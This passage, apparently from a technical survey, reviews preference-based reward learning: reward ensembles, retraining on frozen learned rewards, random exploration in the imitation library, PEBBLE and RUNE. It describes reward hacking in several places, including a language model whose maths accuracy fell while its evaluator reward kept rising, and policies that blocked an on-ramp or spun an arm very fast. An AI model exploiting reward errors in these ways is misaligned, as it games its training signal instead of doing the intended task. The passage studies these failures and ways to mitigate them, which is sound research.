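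The samplers usually stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and some cells there received very high learned rewards. The network's design may explain this. Its input is a list with a 1 for the agent's current cell and a 0 for every other cell, so each cell has its own weights in the first layer. If no segment contains a cell, that cell's weights keep their random starting values. But all cells share the later layers, which training adjusts to give high rewards to good cells inside. An outside cell therefore also gets a high reward if its random weights happen to resemble the weights of a good inside cell.

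Most of these accidental values do no harm, but a policy that maximises reward goes to the cell with the highest one. Suppose 100 unvisited cells have independent, normally distributed errors, and the best real reward lies two standard deviations above their average. Each cell has a 2.3% chance of exceeding that reward, but there is a 90% chance that at least one does.

Averaging makes such extremes rarer. McKinney and colleagues trained each of the ensemble's five members on its own random resample of the comparisons, normalised the outputs separately and used their mean as the reward. The members start from different random weights, so a cell whose reward is too high in one may get an ordinary value from the others. If the members' errors are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √5. The best real reward is then about 4.5 standard deviations above the average,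 and the chance that any of the 100 cells exceeds it drops below one in a thousand. The measured maximum learned rewards were also lower for the ensemble than for single networks.

Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of reward models adds no evidence about states missing from their training data. It also reduces chance overestimates of reward, which can draw a policy into those states. An ensemble can therefore protect a retrained policy from false rewards without helping a stuck policy find anything better.

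### Errors that all the reward models share

The members of an ensemble learn from mostly the same comparisons and usually have the same architecture, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false maximum in the example above is about 39% with five members and never falls below about 21%, however many are added.

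*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument more generally. It divides each evaluator's error into a part specific to that evaluator and a part shared by all of them. Averaging cancels only the specific part, and disagreement between evaluators reveals only that part, so five reward models that agree about a state may all be wrong about it. Methods that use disagreement as an exploration bonus have the same limitation.

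Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models for language models. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. Policies could still exploit errors in both kinds of ensemble, because in some cases all the members made similar mistakes.

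*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar limit under long training. A language model learned to solve school maths problems, with several models' judgements as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator, although the ensemble's reward was smoother. These evaluators judged maths solutions rather than robot behaviour, but the result suggests that the two-room grid, where five networks were enough, is a favourable case. The errors there seem to have come largely from random starting weights, which differ between networks.

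### Cases where retraining works

Larger sampler budgets were not harmful in another of McKinney and colleagues' experiments, which used a 10 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the lower right corner. Training the samplers for longer at first improved both the samplers and the retrained policies, which did slightly better than their samplers. Performance then levelled off, with no significant decline in the retrained policies.

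McKinney and colleagues measured the distance between the learned rewards and the true reward with EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and certain other changes that leave the best policy the same. The distance began to rise after 400,000 steps. A reward model can evidently become less accurate without harming the policies trained on it, at least when the task is to reach one corner.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small grid either finds the best policy for the current learned reward in every round, in which case a retrained policy can do no better or worse, or explores too little, in which case reward learning fails altogether. This makes a gradual decline like the one they saw in HalfCheetah unlikely. The method of retraining may also matter. They explain the HalfCheetah decline by proposing that the reward model guides a policy badly early in its training,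 but in the grids they calculated the new policy directly, so it had no early training stage. The grid result therefore doesn't contradict their explanation, but it shows that longer sampler training is not always harmful.

Results for other simulated robots are mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) applies the same test to a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. With an ordinary reward model, the policy retrained on the four-legged robot did worse than, as well as, or better than the sampler, depending on the number of comparisons. The paper proposes a reward model that also learns how the environment responds to actions. Policies retrained on this model matched or exceeded both the samplers and policies trained on the true reward, possibly because the model can learn about the environment's responses from states that nobody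 has judged. The benefit may not be general, though, since the same addition did not improve on ordinary RLHF in the tomato grid of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*.

### Reward functions fitted to expert play

A reward model can also go wrong without noisy comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward model to predict the true reward for every step. All the steps came from rollouts of an expert policy, so the labels, though perfect, covered only a narrow range of behaviour.

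In one environment, an agent had to reach a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a small grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues checked which pixels affected the learned reward, then tested their hypothesis with hand-made images. The reward model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible and 0 whenever one was. This matches the true reward in ordinary play because the agent hides the block on reaching it. But when they removed the block, the output was close to 1, and when they added a second block, the output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

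The reward model had learned the wrong rule, and its outputs changed a lot in a new version of the grid with blocks in both corners. Policies trained on those outputs still earned almost the same true reward as policies trained on the true reward itself, because reaching a block still raised the learned reward by leaving one fewer block in view. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail if some object in the grid could delete the goal blocks, since the policy would then go to that object instead.

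Their Atari results were worse. After 10 million steps, a policy trained on the true reward scored 360 in Breakout and 1,746 in Seaquest, while policies trained on the learned reward scored 142 and 712. The Seaquest reward model relied mainly on the score display. With the display removed, its output became much noisier, and the policy trained on it scored 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. The Breakout reward model tracked the ball instead, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help.

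These results show that exact labels are not enough to make a learned reward reliable for training new policies. Because all the reward models learned from expert play, we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the narrow data. Comparing them with reward models trained on a mixture of good and bad play would help measure this.

### Retraining on repaired rewards

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method for correcting a hand-written reward. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current corrected reward and pairs its rollouts for comparison with those of a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. In the paper's traffic simulation, a judge compares each of 19 rollouts from one policy with each of 19 from the other, for 361 comparisons per round.

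This rule keeps the same ordinary behaviour in the comparisons in every round, however good the trained policy becomes. The reference policy doesn't have to be skilled, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well. The paper attributes the reference policy's usefulness to the states and actions it covers. When half of the comparisons instead paired two rollouts of the current policy, learning was generally slower and less stable, although this mixture eventually did better in the pandemic simulation.

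The paper also proves a limited guarantee for the rule. Suppose the judge makes no errors, ranks rollouts by how far their actions fall short of the best ones, and compares every rollout of the trained policy with every rollout of the reference policy. If the corrected reward fits all these judgements and the best policy for it stays the same from one round to the next, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The guarantee covers only the policy whose rollouts the judge has compared, so a new policy that behaves differently could still exploit a remaining error in the corrected reward.

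The retraining tests, with three random seeds, used three environments:

- In Traffic Control, the policy steers autonomous vehicles that are merging onto a motorway. The hand-written reward paid for high average speed, and a policy trained on it blocked the on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster.
- In Glucose Monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The hand-written reward put low costs ahead of the patient's health.
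- In the Pandemic environment, the policy sets the level of lockdown. The hand-written reward left out the political cost of restrictions, so the policy kept them strict even when infections were low.

New policies trained on the repaired rewards came close to the best achievable true reward in Traffic Control, Pandemic and Glucose Monitoring. When they were trained for longer than policies had been during the repair process, performance stayed the same or improved in Traffic Control and improved in Pandemic. But in Glucose Monitoring, substantially longer training eventually made the true reward fall.

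The comparisons with the reference policy may explain part of this success, but the setup differed from HalfCheetah in other ways. The hand-written reward already gave sensible values in most states, so the learned part had less to add. The sampler also restarted each round from the reference policy's weights instead of continuing from its latest version. Each round was therefore something like a small retraining test, and the judge could mark down any false reward that a policy reached from that starting point. If the final retrained policies began from the same weights, they also had an easier task than policies starting from random weights.

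Starting over in each round would also help explain the decline in Glucose Monitoring. A false reward that takes more training to find than any round allowed would never have reached the judge. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as the repair process used. This is sensible, but it restricts one of the main uses of a reusable reward model, which is to train a stronger policy than the one that helped produce it.

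## Mixing random actions into data collection

The simplest way to get more varied comparisons is to have the agent take some random actions while it collects rollouts. This could help with both of the failures described so far. A stuck policy might reach better states by chance, and a policy that already does well would again produce some of the clumsy segments needed for retraining.

Different ways of adding random actions reach different states. Many systems use random rollouts only at the start, before the policy has learned anything. These rollouts give the reward model examples of what an unskilled agent does, but only in states that such an agent can reach. A system can also keep adding fully random rollouts throughout training. This keeps poor behaviour in the data, but each of these rollouts still starts the task from scratch. Adding noise to the trained policy's actions instead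 makes the agent leave a familiar route partway through, so it can reach states that random play almost never would.

Another option is to keep the policy itself random, for example with the entropy bonus that Christiano and colleagues adjusted for their robot tasks. This changes both the policy's training and its final behavior. Inserting random actions only while collecting segments for the judge changes the reward model's data but not how the policy is trained.

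### The exploration setting in the imitation library

The open-source Python library imitation implements the method of Christiano and colleagues and includes a setting for random exploration. According to the imitation documentation, it may help if the policy "explores too little and gets stuck with a wrong reward", which is the failure in the corridor. Three numbers control it:

- The exploration fraction, f, is the share of the steps collected for comparison that come from exploratory rollouts. The default is 0.
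- The switching probability, s, is the chance after each action that the program draws again who acts next. The default is 0.5.
- The random-choice probability, p, is the chance that such a draw picks random actions instead of the trained policy. The default is also 0.5.

In the imitation code, an exploratory rollout starts with a random choice between the trained policy and random actions. That choice stays in effect until the next random choice, which doesn't depend on the previous one and can select the same option again.

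With the defaults, every draw picks random actions half of the time, so half of the exploratory steps are random. A run of random actions ends only if the program draws again (probability 0.5) and the draw picks the policy (also 0.5), which gives a chance of 0.25 after each step. Random runs therefore last 1/0.25 = 4 steps on average. In general,

$$\text{random share of all steps} = f\,p, \qquad \text{mean length of a random run} = \frac{1}{s(1-p)}$$

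If the program chose again between the policy and random actions after every step, half of the exploratory actions would still be random, but each run of random actions would last only two steps on average. Longer runs take the agent further from its usual route before the policy takes over, though the policy may well lead it straight back.

Other values of the same three numbers reproduce other forms of random exploration:

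| Kind of exploration | f | s | p | Random share of all steps | Mean random run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented Pendulum example | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 4 steps |
| A few fully random rollouts in every round | 0.05 | any | 1 | 5% | the whole rollout |
| Light noise on every rollout | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.1 steps |

In each round, the program takes the most recent rollouts from the policy's last training phase, generates more with the current policy if needed, and adds the exploratory ones. It then cuts random segments from all these rollouts, pairs them at random, and has a script judge each pair. The program uses the exploratory rollouts only to train the reward model, not the policy.

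Exploratory rollouts therefore affect the policy only indirectly, through the reward model. If a rollout finds a better state and the judge prefers the segment that contains it, the learned reward for that state rises, but the policy still has to reach that state through its own exploration before it can benefit. The demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues had a more direct effect because they trained the policy as well as the reward model.

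### What a fraction of 5% provides

The example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* trains an agent to swing a pendulum upright, using 200 comparisons and an exploration fraction of 0.05. If 5% of segments are exploratory and segments are paired at random, 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95) contain one exploratory and one ordinary segment, 90.25% contain two ordinary segments, and 0.25% contain two exploratory segments. Out of 200 comparisons, that is an average of 19 mixed pairs and 0.5 pairs with two exploratory segments.

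In the published log in imitation's *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, 200 of the 4,000 steps collected in the first round were exploratory. A pendulum rollout lasts 200 steps, so this was one rollout out of 20. Because the program keeps whole rollouts, it rounds the exploratory share up, to about 6% of steps over the whole run. This raises the expected number of mixed pairs from 19 to about 24.

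The judge may never see the interesting part of these rollouts. In the first round, the program cut 40 segments of 100 steps from the 20 rollouts, and there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that none came from the exploratory one. The position within the rollout matters even more. A segment includes the last of the 200 steps only if it starts at the latest of 101 possible positions, so the last step of a given rollout has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 40 segments, compared with about 87% for a step in the middle. The library's documentation mentions this bias. It works against exploration because states that take many actions to reach tend to come late in a rollout.

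This example also probably doesn't need the extra randomness, at least early on. Its policy has an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, and ordinary rollouts include the policy's own random variation. In the log, the standard deviation of the policy's torques rises from 1.03 to 1.09. Torques drawn uniformly from the permitted range of −2 to 2 would have a standard deviation of 1.15, so the policy was already acting almost as randomly as the added exploration would. The setting would matter more in a longer run if the policy became more certain of its actions.

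The documentation gives little reason to prefer 5% to any other number. A comment in the notebook lists the exploration fraction among 14 settings that the developers roughly tuned to reach reasonable performance. A version of the same example in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* sets the fraction to 0, but it also changes other settings. The notebook's results provide little evidence for 5% because it runs only 5 rounds instead of the recommended 60, and the agent's true reward never improves.

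### When the judge marks down a discovery

Most pairs of an exploratory and an ordinary segment change the reward model little. A segment in which half the actions are random usually looks worse than one from the trained policy, and the reward model soon predicts this. If it gives the ordinary segment a 99% chance of being preferred, the error that drives the update is 0.01 when the judge agrees and 0.99 when the judge prefers the exploratory segment. The update is 99 times as large in the second case, so exploration is worth including even though such cases are rare.

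However, a segment can contain a valuable discovery and still lose the comparison. Suppose an ordinary segment earns a true reward of 1 at each of its 100 steps. An exploratory segment earns 1 on each of 50 steps under the policy, nothing on 46 random steps, and 10 on each of 4 steps in a new and much better state. The totals are 100 and 90, so the judge prefers the ordinary segment. Training on this comparison then lowers the learned reward of whatever occurs more often in the losing segment, including the new state.

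Comparing the exploratory segment with an equally clumsy one that misses the new state would correct this, since the first earns 90 and the second 50. But if 5% of segments are exploratory, only one pair in 400 consists of two exploratory segments. Shorter segments would also help. In a 10-step segment, the 4 good steps alone earn 40, while the ordinary behaviour earns 10.

A larger fraction provides more useful pairs of both kinds, but it leaves fewer comparisons of the policy's ordinary behaviour with itself, and these comparisons refine what the policy already does well. At a fraction of 0.5, half of the pairs are mixed, a quarter are entirely exploratory, and only a quarter are ordinary comparisons.

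### A test with and without random actions

A limited search found no experiment that compares several exploration fractions with everything else held fixed. The closest compares no added noise with one level of noise in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of very small environments that each test one ability of a reward-learning method. Freire and colleagues ran an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method with a scripted judge and found that its results varied a lot between random seeds. They suspected this was because the compared segments were too similar.

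They then tried three changes separately, with 15 seeds each:

- When collecting rollouts for comparison, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. This corresponds to the last row of the table above.
- The policy learned more slowly, so that its own actions stayed random for longer.
- The policy received an exploration bonus for states and actions that were uncommon in the comparisons.

Random actions gave the most stable results. In every environment, the true reward was comparable to the original method's or substantially higher. The exploration bonus helped in some environments but did badly in two with large state spaces, where Freire and colleagues suspect it made the agent explore too much.

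The Branching environment tests exploration directly. The agent has to choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. All three changes improved the results there, although slower learning helped only modestly. Random actions also significantly improved the results in LargestSum, where the agent sees 50 numbers and has to say which half has the larger sum. Freire and colleagues think that more balanced labels explain this. A policy that has drifted towards always giving the same answer produces few examples of the other one, and random actions produce more of them.

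The noise affected only the rollouts that the judge saw, so the improvement came through the reward model. This is decent evidence that some noise is better than none. But the environments are tiny, and testing only 0% and 10% doesn't show whether 2.5% would be enough or 30% too much.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of what more randomness does. In NoisyObs, the agent starts in a corner of a small grid and has to reach the centre and stay there. Its input contains its coordinates and some irrelevant random values. Freire and colleagues varied the number of random values from 5 to 500, with 24 seeds at each setting. Results differed widely between seeds with 5 random values. With 500, they were more consistent, but the best result was worse. The average was highest with 50.

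The proposed explanation is that random, irrelevant inputs make the agent's behaviour more random, which stabilises training but makes the true reward harder to recover. If random actions have the same effects, an intermediate amount works best. The comparison is loose, though, because irrelevant inputs also make the policy harder to learn, whereas inserted random actions do not.

A proper test would use fractions such as 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, keep the number of comparisons fixed, and measure both the sampler and the policies retrained on the frozen reward model. The best fraction might differ between the two. In the HalfCheetah experiment of McKinney and colleagues, a fraction of 0.05 would have turned about 190 of the 2,000 comparisons into mixed pairs, late in training as well as early. Those pairs might have supplied the missing examples of slow and clumsy running.

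### Random rollouts only at the start

LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, collects fully random rollouts only at the start. It divides its environment steps into nine equal parts. The first is random, and the policy produces the other eight as it trains. All comparisons in the first of eight rounds therefore come from random behaviour. The random rollouts stay in the pool from which LEOPARD draws segments, so later rounds can still compare a random segment with a skilled one, although LEOPARD favours newer rollouts.

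The paper doesn't test LEOPARD without the random start, but its results for comparisons alone show how well training can do from such a start. In HalfCheetah, comparisons alone earned a true reward of 4,960, about the same as the 5,020 from demonstrations alone. In Ant, a four-legged robot, comparisons alone earned 1,510, about half the 3,000 from demonstrations alone.

In Cliff Walking, comparisons alone seem to have failed completely. The agent must walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal within 250 steps. It loses 1 for each step before the goal and 100 for each fall, and earns 5 for each step at the goal. The average true reward over 16 seeds was −252. An agent that never falls and never reaches the goal would get −250, so the agents had evidently learned little beyond avoiding the edge. With demonstrations alone, the average was 580.

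The total budget in Cliff Walking was 256,000 steps, so about 28,000 steps, or 114 rollouts, were random. Random walking near a cliff leads to many falls and few visits to the goal. As with the early clips in Pong, the first comparisons therefore probably taught the reward model that falling is bad but little about the goal, even though the scripted judge in Cliff Walking gave credit for getting closer to it.

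The learning algorithms may explain part of the difference between the environments. The HalfCheetah and Ant experiments used soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random throughout training. The Cliff Walking experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which has no such built-in objective, only an optional entropy bonus. The HalfCheetah and Ant policies may therefore have kept exploring after the random rollouts ended. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the results only suggest this explanation.

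### Noise around a skilled policy

The experiments in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* use a much wider range of noise. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while it took a random action 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. A script compared every pair among 324 such rollouts, producing 52,326 comparisons. The dataset is very large and varied compared with those in the other experiments, ranging from expert behaviour to entirely random actions.

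The paper compares this method with another source of variety, rollouts from policies saved at different stages of training, on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The noisy rollouts gave similar or better results. Partly trained policies make systematic mistakes, which are more realistic than the random mistakes of noisy experts, but that realism didn't help on this task.

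Neither kind of variety made the learned rewards reliable. The table shows the success rates of policies trained on the learned reward and on the true reward, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

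In all three tasks the reward model scored the failed policy above the successful one, so the search didn't cause the failures. More comparisons helped a lot in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with the full set, but barely helped in the other two. In HalfCheetah, the reward model ranked the better policy first when trained on enough comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the task's simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

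The policies failed in states that the noisy data had left out. The Reacher policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. High speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the reward model extended that trend to speeds outside the data. Random actions would seldom have produced such speeds, because random pushes mostly cancel out. Ignoring friction, 50 pushes of size 1 in random directions add up to about 7 in one direction or the other, while 50 pushes in the same direction add up to 50. In the feeding task, most rollouts approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned that further back is better, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

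Even a dataset with six levels of noise can thus miss behaviour that a trained policy easily finds, because training can teach the policy to repeat an action, which noise does only by chance. Testing the reward model on similar data doesn't reveal this problem. A larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on states generated by switching between the expert and random actions (EPIC distances of 0.210 and 0.233), but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 and 0.598).

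The paper's 50-round loop added rollouts from the misbehaving policy so that the judge could mark them down. This wasn't enough, even with a wide initial range of noise. The loop added no new noisy rollouts, so it doesn't show whether continued noise would have helped.

D-REX ranks rollouts by the amount of noise in them, so nobody has to compare them. It assumes that more random actions make a demonstrator's performance worse on average, in which case a rollout with 20% noise should usually beat one with 60%. This is reasonable for a competent demonstrator, but it would be a bad way to help a policy escape a local optimum. The useful rollouts there are the rare ones in which a random action leads to something better, and a ranking by noise would place them near the bottom.

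### Twenty correct choices in a row

Random actions can only supply a comparison if they reach the state in question. This is easy in the corridor, where three steps to the right are enough. In Branching, purely random actions complete the ten choices once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, which is rare but feasible in simulation. If the path required 20 choices, they would succeed on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. A 95% chance of at least one success would take 3.1 million attempts, or 63 million steps at 20 steps each. By comparison, the whole Pendulum example collects about 2,600 exploratory steps.

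Adding noise to a trained policy works much better if the policy already knows most of the path. Suppose the agent acts at random 10% of the time. With two actions to choose from, a random action matches the policy's choice half of the time, so the agent departs from the policy at 5% of the steps. If the policy gets w of the 20 choices wrong, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

$$0.05^{\,w} \times 0.95^{\,20-w}$$

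| Wrong choices in the policy | Attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 53 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 |
| 4 | 360,000 |
| 5 | 6.9 million |
| 10 | 17 trillion |

Adding noise to the policy's actions therefore works better than acting purely at random if the policy gets at most four of the 20 choices wrong. With five or more wrong, it works worse, because the agent keeps repeating the policy's mistakes. This is a serious problem for a policy in a local optimum, whose route may have little in common with the best one.

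The default exploratory rollouts in imitation are noisier, which makes completing the path less likely for a policy that already knows it and more likely for one that doesn't. If the policy knew all 20 choices, an exploratory rollout would complete the path only about 1.6% of the time, compared with 36% under the lighter noise. If the policy were wrong at every choice, the agent would need to take 20 random actions in a row, all correct, which happens about once in 500 million attempts. No setting suits both cases, and nobody can tell which case applies without the true reward.

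These odds assume that nothing before the twentieth choice distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. If the judge could identify each correct choice as it was made, and the policy retained what it learned, a perfect learner would need at most 21 attempts, because each mistake would use up one attempt and reveal the right action. Most real tasks probably fall between these extremes. Where the judge can't detect partial progress, raising the fraction of random actions to any plausible level barely changes the odds, and the agent needs some way to remember where it has been and go further.

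## Rewarding the policy for visiting new or uncertain states

Random actions fail on a path of 20 choices because no attempt builds on the ones before it. An exploration bonus can change this by adding reward for states that the agent has seldom visited or whose reward is still uncertain. The policy then learns to reach these states and can explore further from them.

When the reward is learned, a novelty bonus can also draw the policy to cell 7 of the corridor, because the bonus doesn't depend on anyone having judged that cell.

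### Spreading out before the first comparison

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, point out that an untrained agent moves incoherently and covers few states, so people find its clips hard to judge. Their method therefore begins with about 10,000 steps of exploration, during which people give no feedback and the policy's only reward is the exploration bonus.

This bonus aims at high state entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent's visits are spread:

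$$H = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)$$

Here p(s) is the share of visits that go to state s. In the corridor, the rollout 4-3-4-3-2-1-1 has an entropy of 1.35. Visits spread evenly over all seven cells would give 1.95, so a policy that maximised entropy would have to visit cells 5, 6 and 7 as well.

A robot's state is a list of continuous numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, which makes counting visits useless. PEBBLE uses distances instead. Suppose the k-th nearest neighbour of state s_i, among N stored states, lies at distance d_i. A ball of that radius contains k of the N states. Its volume in q dimensions is c·d_i^q, where c is a constant, so the density of visits near s_i is about k / (N·c·d_i^q). This gives

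$$-\log p(s_i) \approx q \log d_i + \text{constant}$$

Averaging this over all stored states gives an estimate of the entropy. Lee and colleagues drop the constants and pay the policy

$$r_{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where s_t^(k) is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state. A state whose k-th neighbour is 2 units away earns 0.7, and one whose k-th neighbour is only 0.1 away earns −2.3 (before a rescaling that keeps the size of the bonus steady).

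Ten thousand steps can make behaviour more varied but can't cover a robot's state space. Dividing just ten of its coordinates into three ranges each gives 59,049 combinations.

PEBBLE stops using the bonus when the comparisons start. It then trains the policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience many times. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE relabels its experience by recalculating the reward of every stored step after each reward model update.

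Relabelling makes exploration more valuable than it is in the imitation library, where exploratory rollouts train only the reward model. If the robot passes through a good state while exploring, and a judge later prefers a segment that contains it, relabelling gives the stored visit a high reward. The policy can then learn from that visit without finding the state again.

With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted judge, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A PPO version of the 2017 method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

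Lee and colleagues tested the parts of PEBBLE separately on one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk, with 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. Relabelling significantly improved performance. Adding the exploration phase then made learning faster and raised the final reward. They attribute this to more varied behaviour, which gives the judge better comparisons and so leads to a better learned reward. But the exploration phase also gives the policy a different starting point and fills its memory with varied experience, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better reward model.

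PPO doesn't reuse old experience, yet adding the exploration phase to the PPO version still helped on the four-legged robot and on a two-legged walker, so stored experience can't explain that gain. The different starting policy could. Showing the judge exploratory clips while training the policy from scratch would separate the effect of the clips from that of the starting policy.

### Adding disagreement to the reward

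PEBBLE's bonus ends just when the reward model begins to learn. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep a bonus running while the comparisons come in. Their method, RUNE, trains a reward ensemble of three networks and pays the policy the mean of their outputs plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\, \sigma(s,a), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

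The weight β_t starts at β₀ = 0.05 and shrinks with each training step t. Liang and colleagues tried decay rates ρ of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The bonus loses 99% of its weight after about 4,600 steps at the first rate, 46,000 at the second and 460,000 at the third.

Suppose the three reward models give these values to a familiar state and an uncertain one, and ρ is 0.0001:

| State | Outputs | Mean | Standard deviation | Total at the start | Total after 10,000 steps |
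|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Uncertain | 0.79, 0.49, 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.502 | 0.495 |

At first the bonus gives the uncertain state a slightly higher total reward than the familiar one. By step 10,000 the bonus's weight has fallen to 0.018, and the familiar state has the higher total again. If a judge has compared segments from the uncertain state in the meantime, the three outputs will also be closer together, and their mean may have risen or fallen.

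The bonus is small. RUNE keeps each network's output between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three outputs can't exceed 0.94, and with a weight of 0.05 the bonus can't exceed 0.047 per step. The same weight would not have made the agent go right in the corridor, where the learned total was 6 for going left and −2 for going right. If the reward models disagreed about cells 5 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1 and agreed everywhere else, the six steps there would earn a total bonus of 0.3. The weight would have to be above 1.3 to close the gap of 8. RUNE probably helps most early in training, while the learned rewards of the alternatives are still close together, and is much less able to outweigh a reward model that is confidently wrong.

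Disagreement also depends on the networks starting from different random weights. Three copies of the corridor's table of zeros would all still hold zero in the cells that nobody had judged, so the bonus there would be zero.

### Results over five runs

Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a scripted judge that made no errors. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final success rate over five runs. Button Press used PPO and the other tasks used PEBBLE. Both versions had the initial exploration phase, so the table shows what further exploration added.

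| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.8 ± 0.08 | 0.9 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1 ± 0 |
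| Door Close | 1,000 | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 1 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

No single row of this table is strong evidence. Four complete successes and one complete failure would give a result of 0.8 ± 0.4, so the whole difference in Sweep Into with 10,000 comparisons may be due to one failed run. If RUNE made no difference and one of the ten runs failed, that run would be in the group without RUNE half of the time. Five successes in five runs are also weak evidence of reliability, since a method that fails 45% of the time would produce them in one experiment out of twenty. With 25 runs of each version, a failure rate of 20% would typically produce five failures. If all five were in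 the group without RUNE, chance would be a poor explanation, since that split would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time.

The pattern across tasks is more convincing. RUNE had the higher mean in 12 of the 14 rows and tied in the other two, so every task favours it at one budget or both. However, Liang and colleagues tuned the decay rate and reported the best setting when they compared bonuses, and they may have done the same here. If the bonus did nothing, the best of three settings would still beat a single baseline on any given task three times out of four, and would win on all seven tasks 13% of the time.

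In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) independently reran PEBBLE and RUNE on six Meta-World tasks, again with five runs and a scripted judge, but with only 250 or 1,000 comparisons. The average success rate was 53% for PEBBLE and 60% for RUNE. RUNE did better on three tasks, the same on one and worse on two, including Door Lock, where success fell from 82% to 54%. Ni and colleagues also added RUNE's bonus to MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the action values learned from it predict the judge's choices. With MRN, the bonus helped on all six tasks and raised average success from 54% to 70%. These results support a modest average benefit, but they aren't enough to predict whether RUNE will help on a particular task.

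Liang and colleagues also compared RUNE with three bonuses that ignore the judge's answers. The first keeps PEBBLE's reward for distance from earlier states in place throughout training. The second rewards errors in predicting the next state, and the third rewards disagreement among five networks that predict it. All three helped PEBBLE learn with fewer steps, and RUNE helped more on every task tested. The comparison used learning curves over five runs, with each bonus at its best setting. RUNE also takes less compute than the two prediction bonuses because it uses reward models that the method trains anyway.

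RUNE's reward models were closer to the true reward by the EPIC distance, but the states for this measurement came from random rollouts. The Reacher experiments with noisy experts showed that a reward model can look better on such states and be worse on the ones that trained policies visit. Training new policies on RUNE's frozen reward models would be a more direct test, but this comparison didn't include it.

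### Returning to states that people have seen

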